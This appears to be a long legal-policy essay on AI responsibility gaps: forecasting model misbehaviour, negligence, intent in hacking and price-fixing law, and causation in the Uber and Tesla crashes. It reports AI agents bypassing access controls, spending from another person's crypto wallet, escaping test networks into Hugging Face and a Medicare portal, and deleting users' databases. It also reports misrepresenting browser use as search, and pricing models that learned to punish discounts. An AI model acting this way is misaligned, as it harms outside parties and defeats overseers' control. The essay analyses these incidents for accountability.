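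They propose changing the model instead, by training it with a penalty for the gap between forecast and outcome. In two small experimental tasks, this cut the forecast's squared error by factors of 14 to 60. Predictability is therefore partly a design choice, which bears on Sætra's worry that developers might benefit from unpredictable systems. If such training becomes cheap and works on large models, developers who skip it will find it harder to claim that nobody could have foreseen the model's outputs.

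Angell and colleagues estimate p itself from fewer answers. They make a deliberately unsafe version of a model, collect harmful answers from it, and reduce the weight of each answer by how much less likely the original model was to produce it. If 100 of 500 answers from the unsafe version are harmful, and each was 2,000 times less likely in the original, the estimated rate is (100/500) × (1/2,000), or 1 in 10,000. Measuring that rate directly would take many thousands of answers. However, the estimate applies to only one wording of a question. Llama-3.1-8B had roughly a 1 in 8 million chance of answering one hostile question harmfully, but the chance was 28 per cent for the riskiest of 25 ordinary rewordings.

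The evidence closest to a real release comes from OpenAI. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took past ChatGPT conversations, removed the old model's last reply and had the new model write one. Automated graders then counted misbehaviour in 20 categories. For GPT-5.4, the team fixed its forecasts before looking at the results from actual use, though it had changed the method slightly after the release. Across several releases, where a category's rate changed by at least half, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 92 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. The typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026).

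For GPT-5.4, however, the simulation did no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same. Its worst error was on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator and presents this as a search. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. They attribute most of the error to differences between the simulation and the real software, which engineers can probably reduce.

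Calculator hacking was also the only significant new kind of misalignment that the team knew of in ChatGPT conversations across these releases, and the team's simulation would have revealed it in advance. This is fairly strong evidence that common misbehaviour in ordinary chat falls into categories that a developer can list. It is little evidence about rare misbehaviour, because OpenAI does not expect the method to measure anything rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. At 20 billion messages a week, a failure at that rate would occur 100,000 times a week. OpenAI has also written on its alignment blog that "unknown unknowns" inevitably appear only in real use.

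### What the incidents of 2026 add

Agents are harder to forecast than chatbots because what they do depends on websites, files and passwords that a simulation has to imitate. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that by mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases in which its models ignored instructions or did things nobody had authorised. Most happened in May or June. OpenAI learned of three of the four newest cases only in August or September.

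In one case, a model doing a research task got past a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. In another, a model found someone else's cryptocurrency wallet and made a payment from it to finish a task. Both models' written reasoning included doubts about whether the action was permitted or ethical, but they went ahead anyway. A monitor that read this reasoning might have caught both actions.

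On 18 June, an OpenAI research model entered a restricted statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The company notified Services Australia, the agency concerned, on 10 September, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026). The model reached public and non-public files, according to Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026), but OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached individual patients' records.

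Anthropic's models have also broken into other organisations' systems during tests, as Stan (2026) describes in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?*. Anthropic's assessment in September covered four such incidents. The models' instructions described a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet, and Anthropic concluded that they had discounted evidence that the environment was real. Makers can foresee that engineers will sometimes misconfigure a network, even if they don't understand how a model learns.

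These cases show that unauthorised access occurs at more than one company, but they do not show how often, because the published list does not include the number of test runs. Nineteen cases would be alarming among 20,000 runs but might be hard to prevent among 20 billion. The list also contains only what OpenAI noticed and chose to publish.

### When a surprise becomes a known risk

In negligence cases, courts judge a decision by what a reasonable person would have known when making it. For OpenAI's hacking tests, that knowledge grew quickly. Engineers had already known for years that systems find unwanted ways to raise a score. In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents reach the internet without permission. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that on 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged agents moving through the company's network, and the staff on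 duty decided the test did not need to stop. The agents entered Hugging Face's systems in July.

OpenAI could perhaps have called an escape surprising in May, but by the end of June it would have had trouble arguing that this kind of event was unforeseeable. That would not settle whether the company was careless. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked by Its Own Rogue AI* (2026) quotes a report in which the company conceded that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals could have led to an earlier response. Because hindsight makes any warning look clearer than it was, a court would want to know how many similar alerts had turned out to be harmless.

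A new incident often changes what reasonable care requires, even when it reveals no new category of harm. Suppose a company believes, on good evidence, that each test of its agents has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a break-in that would cost an outsider $2 million. The expected harm is $200 per test, so under the Hand formula the company need not spend $5,000 per test on constant monitoring. Then it finds that agents reached the internet in 2 of its last 200 tests. If half of such escapes lead to a break-in, the expected harm is $10,000 per test, and skipping the monitoring is now negligent.

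The company cannot avoid this result by failing to look. Negligence covers what a developer should have known as well as what it did know, so a court could ask whether ordinary monitoring would have revealed the June incidents before August. Some reporting rules are more lenient. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* explains that the deadlines in an EU code for AI developers run from when the provider becomes aware of an incident.

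Developers can learn from incidents at other companies only if someone publishes them. In September, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed that its agents had written to outside websites. Independent researchers had found about 17,000 posts on a nearly abandoned German wiki, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). A rival firm could hardly have been careless for ignoring an incident it had no way of knowing about. By contrast, once Hugging Face and OpenAI published their accounts in July, every company running similar tests had notice of the danger.

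OpenAI has since blocked its models from the live internet during training and testing, and extended its monitoring to all of that activity. A court might expect similar steps from a careful developer from now on. In American federal courts, a claimant generally cannot use such later improvements to prove that the company was negligent, but can use them to show that a precaution was feasible if the company denies it.

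The OECD incident monitor's entry *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) reports that in July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol deleted users' files and entire databases, although the company had warned of such risks. The entry is an AI-written summary, so it is weak evidence on the details. The warning would make it hard for OpenAI to call the losses unforeseeable. It also informed deployers and users of the risk, so it could count against a business that let the agent delete files without keeping a backup.

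A developer who releases a system knowing that a failure will happen 20,000 times a week may still win a negligence case if the developer has taken every precaution worth its cost. Better forecasts would therefore not remove Hawthorne's doubt about negligence.

### Categories that cover everything

Defenders of the responsibility gap can object that whether a harm was foreseeable depends on how broadly its category is defined. If the category is "an AI system does something harmful", every harm was foreseeable, and the foreseeability requirement no longer protects anyone. If the category is as narrow as "an agent enters a Medicare statistics portal", almost no harm was foreseeable.

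British courts have struggled with foreseeability for decades. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workers left an open manhole in Edinburgh with paraffin lamps around it. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, and an explosion burned him badly. Nobody could have expected the explosion, but the House of Lords held the defendants liable because burns from a lamp were foreseeable. A year later, in *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing*, a cover fell into a vat of molten chemicals and caused an eruption that burned a worker. The Court of Appeal accepted that a splash was foreseeable but treated the eruption as different, and the worker lost, although both victims' injuries could be described as burns from a known source of heat.

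One sensible limit is to accept a category only if a careful developer who knew about it would have known what precautions to take. "Agents may get out of the test network" meets this standard, because the developer could improve the isolation and have someone watch the traffic. So does "the model may be unreliable for people whose pay pattern is rare in the records", since the bank could send those applications to a loan officer. "AI may cause harm" fails, because it is so broad that the only precaution would be to build nothing.

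The limit can also show that a developer drew its categories too narrowly. A company that expected agents to break in only during hacking tests would have isolated those tests and left others open, yet the model that took the hospital data was doing research. Hilbert's test has a similar limit, since it requires a reasonable alternative design as well as a foreseeable category. But he would also presume a defect whenever harm falls within a foreseeable category, unless the company proves otherwise. Under that rule, a broad category would leave almost every developer having to prove that its system was not defective.

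### Forecasts that outsiders could check

Predictions that can fail would provide better evidence. Before each release, a developer could tell an independent body the categories of harm it expects, the likely range for the rate of each, and the precaution it has taken. Six months later, people who had not seen the list would describe the serious incidents, and others would match those descriptions to the categories. This would reduce the temptation to stretch a category to fit what happened.

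If 95 of 100 serious incidents matched a predicted category narrow enough to suggest a precaution, unpredictability would rarely be a good excuse. If only 40 did, Matthias would be largely right about those systems. Predicted rates would need separate scoring, because a developer could name every category correctly and still expect only a twentieth of the harm that occurred, as happened with calculator hacking.

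OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-5.4 come close to such a trial for ordinary chat, but the company chose the categories, ran the graders and held the data. OpenAI says the most informative evidence is often available only to the laboratories. Outsiders can make rougher estimates. When Williams and colleagues replaced OpenAI's recent conversations with a public collection from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. Such a trial matters more for agents than for chatbots, because agents' failures are rarer, less well measured and could do much more damage.

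Judges will have to decide in actual cases how narrowly to describe a category, because that question can't be settled by forecasting. They will perhaps begin with the hacking lawsuit that OpenAI already faces.

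## Whether anyone can be guilty of a wrong that requires intent

By July 2026, OpenAI had good reason to expect that its agents might escape from a test, but expecting a break-in is different from intending one. Negligence depends on what a careful company would have expected, while many crimes require proof of what somebody actually had in mind. When a system finds its own way to a goal, there may be nobody who intended what it did.

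American criminal law commonly distinguishes four mental elements. Suppose an AI agent breaks into a stranger's computer during a test.

| Mental element | What the person running the test thought beforehand |
|---|---|
| Purpose | I want the agent to break in |
| Knowledge | The agent will almost certainly break in |
| Recklessness | There is a serious risk of a break-in and no good reason to take it, but I will run the test anyway |
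| Negligence | Nothing, although a careful person would have noticed the risk |

Lawmakers can make a company pay for unintended harm, but they cannot create intent where nobody had any. The responsibility gap is therefore hardest to close for wrongs that require intent, such as hacking and price-fixing.

### Hacking that nobody ordered

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 is the main US federal hacking law. One of its central provisions makes it a crime to "intentionally" access a computer without authorization and thereby obtain information. A hotel employee who guesses a rival's password to find out its prices commits this crime. If the employee asks an AI agent only to find out the prices and the agent guesses the password, apparently nobody has committed it, because the employee did not intend the break-in and prosecutors cannot charge the agent. The employee would be guilty if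 they had told the agent to break in.

At a Senate subcommittee hearing on 30 September 2026, Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, suggested replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the published accounts of the Hugging Face intrusion. He said the result would read "like a criminal indictment containing the defendant's own confession of guilt" (Johnson, 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*).

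The substitution matters because an American company is generally guilty of a crime that an employee commits on the job, at least partly for the company's benefit, and the employee's intent counts as the company's. One of OpenAI's agents called the plan "clearly infrastructure hacking" in its reasoning, which would be damning evidence against an employee. But current law does not treat an agent's reasoning as a guilty state of mind attributable to the company. Ohm's comparison shows how serious the conduct was, but it assumes an intent that the law does not recognize in an agent.

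Ohm saw a place for criminal law but warned that the need to prove intent, a standard written for human perpetrators, could limit its use (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*, 2026). He pointed to state tort law and the federal ban on unfair and deceptive practices as other options. He also urged lawmakers to consider strict liability when agents cause physical injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure (Liu, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, 2026).

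Another of his proposals, LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, would let victims sue developers and deployers under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The Act already lets people sue, but only over violations of the Act, so plaintiffs face the same problem of intent. A new right to sue would help mainly if Congress dropped the intent requirement.

Prosecutors must also be ready to prove that the defendant "was aware of the facts that made the defendant's ...", according to Justice Department guidance that Johnson quotes. Leonard Bailey, who used to head a cybersecurity unit at the department, told Johnson that he would not consider a charge under the Act as it stands. In June, President Trump ordered the Attorney General to prioritise hacking cases that involve AI, but an executive order cannot change what prosecutors have to prove.

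### Recklessness and what a company knows

In *AI Gone Rogue*, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), lawyers at Ballard Spahr, see more room for a prosecution. They rely on a provision about someone who "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization" and as a result "recklessly causes damage". They argue that switching off a powerful hacking model's safeguards and testing it with even a restricted internet connection could be reckless.

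That may well be reckless, but under this provision recklessness applies only to the damage. The prosecution would still have to prove that somebody intended the access.

The precedents they cite have the same limit. In 1988, a student named Robert Morris released a program that copied itself across university, government and military computers. He had not meant to damage them, but an appeals court upheld his conviction because the law required intent only for the access. Morris did intend the access, since he had written the program to enter computers he had no permission to use. In *Bowen v. Porsche Cars*, a 2021 ruling let an owner pursue a claim that a remote software update had damaged his car, but Porsche had sent the update on purpose. Nobody has shown that anyone at OpenAI meant its agents to enter Hugging Face's systems.

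Ryan Calo, a director of the Tech Policy Lab at the University of Washington, doubts that a criminal case would succeed. He thinks the company would have to be at least reckless, by which he means it was "substantially certain" that the crime would occur and went ahead anyway. That standard is closer to the usual definition of knowledge. Recklessness normally requires awareness of a serious risk, which would be easier to prove against a company that had already seen agents escape.

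Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer whom Johnson interviewed, goes further and argues that after several such incidents, a company can no longer say it did not know what its models could do. But a company can know that its agents are able to break in without being almost certain that they will.

The difference narrows when a company runs many tests, because a 1 in 1,000 chance of a break-in per run means about ten break-ins in 10,000 runs. Even so, running the tests probably doesn't amount to knowingly breaking into computers. A construction company that builds enough towers can be nearly sure that some worker will die, but few people would say that it knowingly kills workers. We ask whether the towers were worth the risk and whether the company took proper precautions, which are questions about recklessness or negligence.

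The knowledge may also be scattered among employees. In *United States v. Bank of New England*, a 1987 case about unreported cash withdrawals, an appeals court let the jury combine what different employees knew. At OpenAI, different people dealt with warning signs in May, June and July, so a court could perhaps combine what they knew and find that the company knew its agents had got out. It could not find an intention to enter Hugging Face's computers this way, because combining what several people knew does not produce an intention that none of them had.

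An AI agent can also involve people who know nothing about the crime. In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook considers agents that hire people through online labour platforms. Suppose an agent with a lawful task pays a courier to collect a parcel that belongs to someone else. If a thief had sent the courier, the law would treat the courier as an "innocent agent" and convict the thief. Here the user asked for nothing illegal and the courier suspected nothing, so no one can be convicted under that doctrine.

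### The lawsuits and the Hawley bill

Civil claimants are already testing some of these arguments. On 29 September 2026, a non-profit called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in San Francisco. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) says the claim relies on California's computer-crime law, which covers anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses or "causes to be accessed" a computer. LASST is seeking an order against further unauthorised access but no damages. OpenAI called the intrusion serious but the lawsuit "completely without merit".

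The words "causes to be accessed" fit a company whose agents did the hacking better than the federal wording does, but LASST still has to prove knowledge. According to its complaint, OpenAI took compromised software offline on 5 July and resumed the tests two days later, after which the agents quickly built a new message board. This is fairly good evidence that OpenAI knew about a danger, but it is less clear whether OpenAI knew that the agents would enter another company's systems.

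LASST also cites section 1714.46, California's ban on blaming an AI's autonomy, but that section does not prove what OpenAI knew.

LASST's lawsuit may fail before the court considers intent, because the agents hacked a company, not LASST. LASST says it was injured because its staff spent dozens of hours briefing officials and the public about the incident. The argument is credible, since the California Supreme Court accepted diverted staff time as an injury in 2023, when a doctors' association sued the insurer Aetna. OpenAI can reply that LASST, as an advocacy group, chose to do this work.

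California's own lawsuit alleges unfair competition and a public nuisance, neither of which requires proof that OpenAI intended the break-in. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta sued on 16 November and wants OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the allegedly risky ones. Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable".

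The state also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). OpenAI replied that it has strengthened its safeguards and that the state was singling it out over a challenge every major AI laboratory has identified. Neither case had produced a reported ruling on OpenAI's state of mind by early December.

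Congress could change the mental element. On 1 October, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. Reporting that week, Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, describes the bill as introduced, while LaCasse describes a plan to introduce it. The bill has not become law.

*美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), written in Chinese, summarizes a bill that would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. People who operate an AI agent would face criminal and civil liability if they knew that it would recklessly cause hacking damage. Developers would face both if they failed to take reasonable precautions and knew, or should have known, that their agent could hack.

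Roll Call describes Hawley's plan as liability for "reckless design". But "should have known" is a negligence standard, so under that summary a developer could commit a crime without noticing the risk. If Hawley wants to punish only recklessness, the final text will have to require actual awareness of the risk.

### Prices that rise without an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits a "contract, combination ... or conspiracy" that restrains trade. Sellers who charge the same high price without agreeing to do so therefore usually break no law.

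Suppose two petrol stations face each other across a road. Each buys petrol at $3.20 a gallon, sells it at $3.40 and makes $200 a day on 1,000 gallons. One owner raises the price to $3.60. The other owner could keep the old price and take customers for a day, but expects the first to cut the price again as soon as that happens, and so also charges $3.60. If drivers buy as much as before, each station now makes $400 a day, even though the owners have not spoken to each other.

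Drivers lose as much as they would from a secret deal, but a court would find it hard to say what the second station did wrong. It can hardly order the owner to ignore a sign across the road. A rule against charging too much would require judges to work out the right price for petrol, which they have generally refused to do. Instead, they look for evidence of an agreement, such as messages or a meeting, or for behaviour that would make little sense without an agreement.

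Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues showed in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020) that simple learning programs can reach a similar result. In their main experiment, two programs with the objective of making a profit repeatedly set prices for competing products in a simulated market. Each could choose among 15 prices and remembered both prices from the previous round. Nobody told the programs to cooperate, and they could not communicate.

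The programs used a method called *Q-learning*. Each kept a table of scores Q(s, p), its estimate of the long-run profit from charging price p after the previous prices s. There were 15 × 15 possible pairs of previous prices and 15 possible next prices, so each table had 3,375 scores. After every round, the program updated one of them:

new Q(s, p) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, p) + α × [profit + δ × best Q(s′, p′)]

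Here α controls how quickly the program learns, δ is the weight it gives to future profit, and s′ is the new pair of prices. The programs tried prices at random early on and increasingly chose the price with the highest score.

Calvano and colleagues measured the results with a *profit gain*, which is 0 if profits are at the competitive level and 100 per cent if the sellers do as well as a single monopolist:

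profit gain = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

In the market studied, each seller's profit was about 0.223 under competition and about 0.338 under monopoly. With a representative choice of learning settings, sellers gained on average 85 per cent of the difference, which gave each a profit of about 0.32, or 44 per cent more than under competition. With other settings, the average gain was mostly between 70 and 90 per cent. The gain fell to 64 per cent with three sellers and 56 per cent with four.

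To check whether prices were high because the programs had failed to learn how to compete, the economists forced one program to cut its price. The other cut its price in response, and both prices then gradually rose again. The programs had learned to punish discounts, as the petrol stations did, which usually made a discount unprofitable.

The experiment used a small, stable market, and the programs took about 850,000 rounds on average to settle. With one price change an hour, that would take 97 years. Companies can train programs in simulation first, but real rivals may behave differently from the simulated ones.

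Language models have weakened this objection because they need no such training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had copies of OpenAI's GPT-4 set prices against each other for 300 rounds. The models quickly reached prices above the competitive level, although they were told only to pursue long-run profit. Prices were lower, though still above the competitive level, when the models were also told that undercutting a rival usually increases sales. A shop's employee could write either set of instructions without thinking about competition law.

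Recent laws deal mostly with a different situation, in which competitors use the same software. Since 1 January 2026, California has prohibited companies from using or distributing a "common pricing algorithm" as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and from coercing others into adopting its prices. The state also made such cases easier to start by not requiring claimants to allege facts that tend to rule out independent decisions. A New York law that took effect in December 2025 goes further on rents, covering landlords who "knowingly or with reckless disregard" follow recommendations from software that combines several landlords' data.

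Neither law clearly covers the case Calvano and colleagues studied, in which each seller has its own program that learns only from prices everyone can see. New York's recklessness standard could still be a model for it. Under that standard, a seller might be liable if it saw that its program was punishing rivals' discounts and left it running.

### Recklessness, unsafe release or civil penalties

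The Hawley bill, the New York law and California's lawsuit suggest three ways to deal with missing intent.

| Change | What the state would prove about a break-in | What it would prove about learned high prices |
|---|---|---|
| Accept recklessness | Somebody knew of a serious risk that the agents would break in and ran the test without good reason | Somebody knew the program might coordinate with rivals and used it anyway |
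| Create an offence of unsafe release | The company ran the test without reasonable safeguards, whatever its staff expected | The company used the program without reasonable checks for coordination |
| Use civil penalties | The company broke a civil rule about testing or security | The company broke a civil rule about pricing software |

Accepting recklessness in place of intent is the smallest change. For hacking, Congress would have to apply that standard to the access as well as the damage. However, recklessness requires awareness, so a company whose staff never thought about break-ins might escape liability, while one that studied the risk might be held liable. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record their reasons before they reduce safeguards. Such a record proves that the company knew of the risk, but can also show that it had good reasons and took precautions.

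An offence of unsafe release would cover a company that never thought about the risk. Under Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, employers already commit a crime if they expose the public to risks they could reasonably have prevented, even if nobody is hurt. The Science Museum in London was convicted because bacteria from its cooling system could have reached people outside, and the prosecution did not have to show that anyone had inhaled them. A similar law for AI could cover dangerous tests, including internal ones, before any agent escaped. But it would need standards for isolation and monitoring, which barely exist for pricing programs. One possible check is to run a program against copies of itself and see whether it punishes discounts.

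Krook proposes strict liability for users who take commonly known risks, and offences that require intent for those who knowingly bypass an agent's safeguards. For developers, he suggests strict liability for public harm and systemic risks. This would make prosecution much easier, but a developer that had taken every reasonable precaution could still be convicted.

Civil penalties avoid that result, and the state generally needs to prove only that its case is more likely true than not. The amount can be hard to predict because it depends on how violations are counted. California's unfair-competition law allows up to $2,500 per violation. The maximum for the Hugging Face intrusion would be $2,500 if the whole intrusion counts as one violation, about $1.75 million if each of the roughly 700 agents that took part counts as one, and $44 million if each of the 17,600 recorded actions counts as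 one.

### Whether it is fair to punish without intent

A conviction publicly condemns the defendant and can lead to prison. In *Morissette v. United States* (1952), a scrap collector took old bomb casings from an air force range because he thought the government had abandoned them. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction for theft because the jury had not been allowed to consider whether he honestly believed that. It would be similarly unfair to convict an engineer of hacking because an AI agent did something she neither wanted nor expected.

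American law makes some exceptions to the intent requirement. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rats in a warehouse, although he had told subordinates to deal with them. He was fined $250, and the Court said that an executive who was powerless to prevent a violation would have a defence. According to 葉's summary, Murphy has suggested that executives responsible for hacking agents might go to prison. The argument from *Park* is much weaker when the penalty is years in prison rather than a $250 fine.

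The objection has less force against fining a company for poor safeguards. A company cannot go to prison, and it had a fair chance to obey a rule that specified what it had to do. The offence also needs an accurate name, such as "failing to secure a dangerous test" for what OpenAI allegedly did, because "hacking Hugging Face" implies an aim that nobody has proved. Criminal law can fairly close part of the gap by punishing the choices people made about safeguards and keeping hacking charges for those who intended a break-in or were almost certain one would happen.

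### What a court could settle

In LASST's case, the judge could decide whether a company "knowingly" causes access if it continues testing after its agents have escaped, and whether section 1714.46 affects arguments about knowledge. The judge may decide neither question if LASST's lost staff time does not count as an injury. Even if the judge does decide them, a trial court's ruling would not bind other courts. California's case could end with penalties and new safeguards without a ruling on whether anyone knew that the agents would hack another company.

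Only a court case could settle what the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act means. Cohen and colleagues found in August that no court had decided how to measure intent when an AI system causes an intrusion. A judge might hold that a company intends the access if it releases an agent while practically certain that the agent will break in. That would cover the worst cases without a new statute, but it wouldn't cover a company that merely took a serious risk.

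For pricing, the useful case would involve two sellers that use separate programs, share no supplier and exchange no messages. If one seller knew that its program punished discounts and kept using it, a court would have to decide whether the seller had tacitly agreed with its rival or had only followed the rival's public prices very closely.

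## Whether harm can be traced and shared out among many contributors

Even when a law doesn't require intent, someone usually has to show which decisions caused the harm and, if several people made them, how much responsibility each person bears. Investigators had unusually good evidence on these questions after a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018, when a self-driving Uber test vehicle struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road.

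### Five seconds in Tempe

Uber had fitted a Volvo with its own automated driving system and put one employee, known as a safety driver, behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. According to *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian.

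| Seconds before impact | What the software took her for | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not into the Volvo's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternately | Nowhere, or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
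| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the Volvo's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the Volvo's path |

Whenever the software changed its label for the woman, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as something that had just appeared, even when she was halfway across the road. The design made no provision for people crossing away from a crosswalk, so the software could have predicted her path only by labelling her a pedestrian and keeping that label long enough to track her movement.

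By the time the software detected the danger, avoiding Herzberg required harder braking than its design allowed. Uber's engineers had also programmed it to wait one second in such situations, without alerting the driver, in case the alarm was false. The warning sounded 0.2 seconds before the Volvo hit Herzberg at 39 miles an hour. The driver had spent about five of the last six seconds before the impact looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show.

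Uber as a company had anticipated that people would cross away from crosswalks. It trained its safety drivers to expect them, and the drivers said they sometimes met them, but the software's design left them out. Uber later told investigators that its new software would have identified Herzberg and begun braking more than four seconds before the impact, as Fortune (2019) reported.

### The moral crumple zone

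The NTSB named the driver's distraction as the probable cause and listed several contributing factors. The people and organisations involved faced very uneven consequences.

| Contributor | Contribution | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver | Looked at her phone instead of the road | Pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' supervised probation |
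| Uber | Assessed risks poorly, rarely checked videos of its drivers and had cut the crew from two to one | Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge it; it settled privately with Herzberg's family and changed its software |
| Arizona | Did not review the safety of test vehicles before allowing them on the road | The NTSB recommended that it start doing so |
| Elaine Herzberg | Crossed away from a crosswalk, with drugs in her blood that can impair judgement | Died |

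The anthropologist Madeleine Elish coined the term *moral crumple zone* for what can happen to someone in Vasquez's position. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human absorbs the blame despite having had limited control over the machine, and this protects the technology and its makers. *Designing Accountable Systems* (Kacianka, 2021) gives the example of "pilot error", which often results from a complicated interaction between pilots and equipment.

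Vasquez fits this description only partly, because she had a good deal of control. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash. But people are very poor at watching for failures in a machine that seldom fails, and Uber did little about that. It is reasonable to blame Vasquez, but harder to explain why she was the only one criminally convicted when the company had designed both the software and the job of supervising it.

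### Finding the cause inside a learned model

The NTSB never explained why the software mistook Herzberg for a vehicle and then a bicycle, but it identified design decisions that mattered, such as discarding her earlier positions and delaying the brakes. Uber had also set the Volvo's own emergency braking to switch off whenever the test system was driving. Volvo simulated the crash with that braking on, using 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. The car missed her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 miles an hour in the other three.

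Tests like this, which change one thing and rerun the events, can find a cause without anyone interpreting a model's learned numbers. The bank could test the supermarket worker's application this way. Suppose the model estimates her chance of default at 31 per cent, but at 6 per cent if the same wages arrive monthly. Since the bank's limit is 8 per cent, the refusal depended on the daily deposits. If an extra $4,000 a year would also have brought her below 8 per cent, the refusal depended on her income too.

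It is harder to explain why training gave daily deposits so much weight. The software company might have to retrain the model without certain records, and do so several times because results can vary with the random seed. But a court deciding whether the bank was careless needs to know whether reasonable tests would have revealed the problem, and it may not need that explanation.

With good logs, investigators can reconstruct which version of a model was running, what input it received, what it did and when. They can also use logs to correct a witness's account. Vasquez told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's data showed that she had not touched it. Her phone was out of view of Uber's cabin camera, so investigators got the evidence about the television show from the streaming companies.

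Logs can't show what nobody recorded, and they seldom show what someone failed to do. The Volvo's data, for example, doesn't show that a second employee should have been in the car. Kacianka recommends modeling a system's possible causes and effects during design, so that engineers know which data they will need if someone has to answer for the results.

### Proving it without the developer's records

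Uber gave the NTSB comprehensive data, but people who sue a company often have to fight for it. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla in Key Largo, Florida, with its driver-assistance system, Autopilot, switched on. He bent down to look for his dropped phone, and the car went through a junction at about 62 miles an hour. It hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

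In the lawsuit that followed, *Benavides v. Tesla*, the victims' lawyers alleged that Tesla had hidden or lost data and video from the seconds before the crash, according to Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million in Autopilot crash*. A forensic expert working for them eventually recovered the data. Tesla said it had made an honest mistake. Claimants who could not afford such an expert might have had to go to trial without the most useful evidence.

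Hilbert would deal with missing evidence by shifting the burden of proof. He imagines a chatbot that a company offers as a health service and that answers a neutral question with dangerous misinformation. The patient cannot trace the answer to any one setting or training decision. Under Hilbert's presumption of a defect for foreseeable kinds of harm, the company would have to prove that it took adequate care and that no reasonable alternative design could have reduced the risk. (The EU's new product rules contain similar presumptions.)

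The presumption matters most when the evidence is missing or evenly balanced. The patient would lose such a case under the ordinary rule, and the company would lose it under Hilbert's. Hilbert's rule seems fair if the company controls the records or failed to keep them. It is less fair to a small travel agency that rents a chatbot and never had access to its training data, so the burden should fall on whoever can obtain the evidence. The presumption also doesn't settle which of several companies caused the defect.

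### What 33 per cent means

In August 2025, the jury in *Benavides* found Tesla 33 per cent responsible. It put the victims' losses at about $129 million and awarded a further $200 million in punitive damages. Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* gives Tesla's share of the compensation for each victim, from which the rest follows:

| | Benavides Leon's family | Angulo | Total |
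|---|---|---|---|
| Full compensation | $59 million | $70 million | $129 million |
| Tesla's 33 per cent | $19.5 million | $23.1 million | $42.6 million |
| The remaining 67 per cent | $39.5 million | $46.9 million | $86.4 million |

McGee was responsible for the remaining 67 per cent and had already settled with the victims. Florida generally makes each party pay only its own share, so the victims bear the difference if his settlement came to less than $86.4 million. Under *joint and several liability*, which applies in some other places, victims can collect the full amount from any one responsible party. Tesla would have owed up to $129 million under that rule, usually minus whatever McGee had paid.

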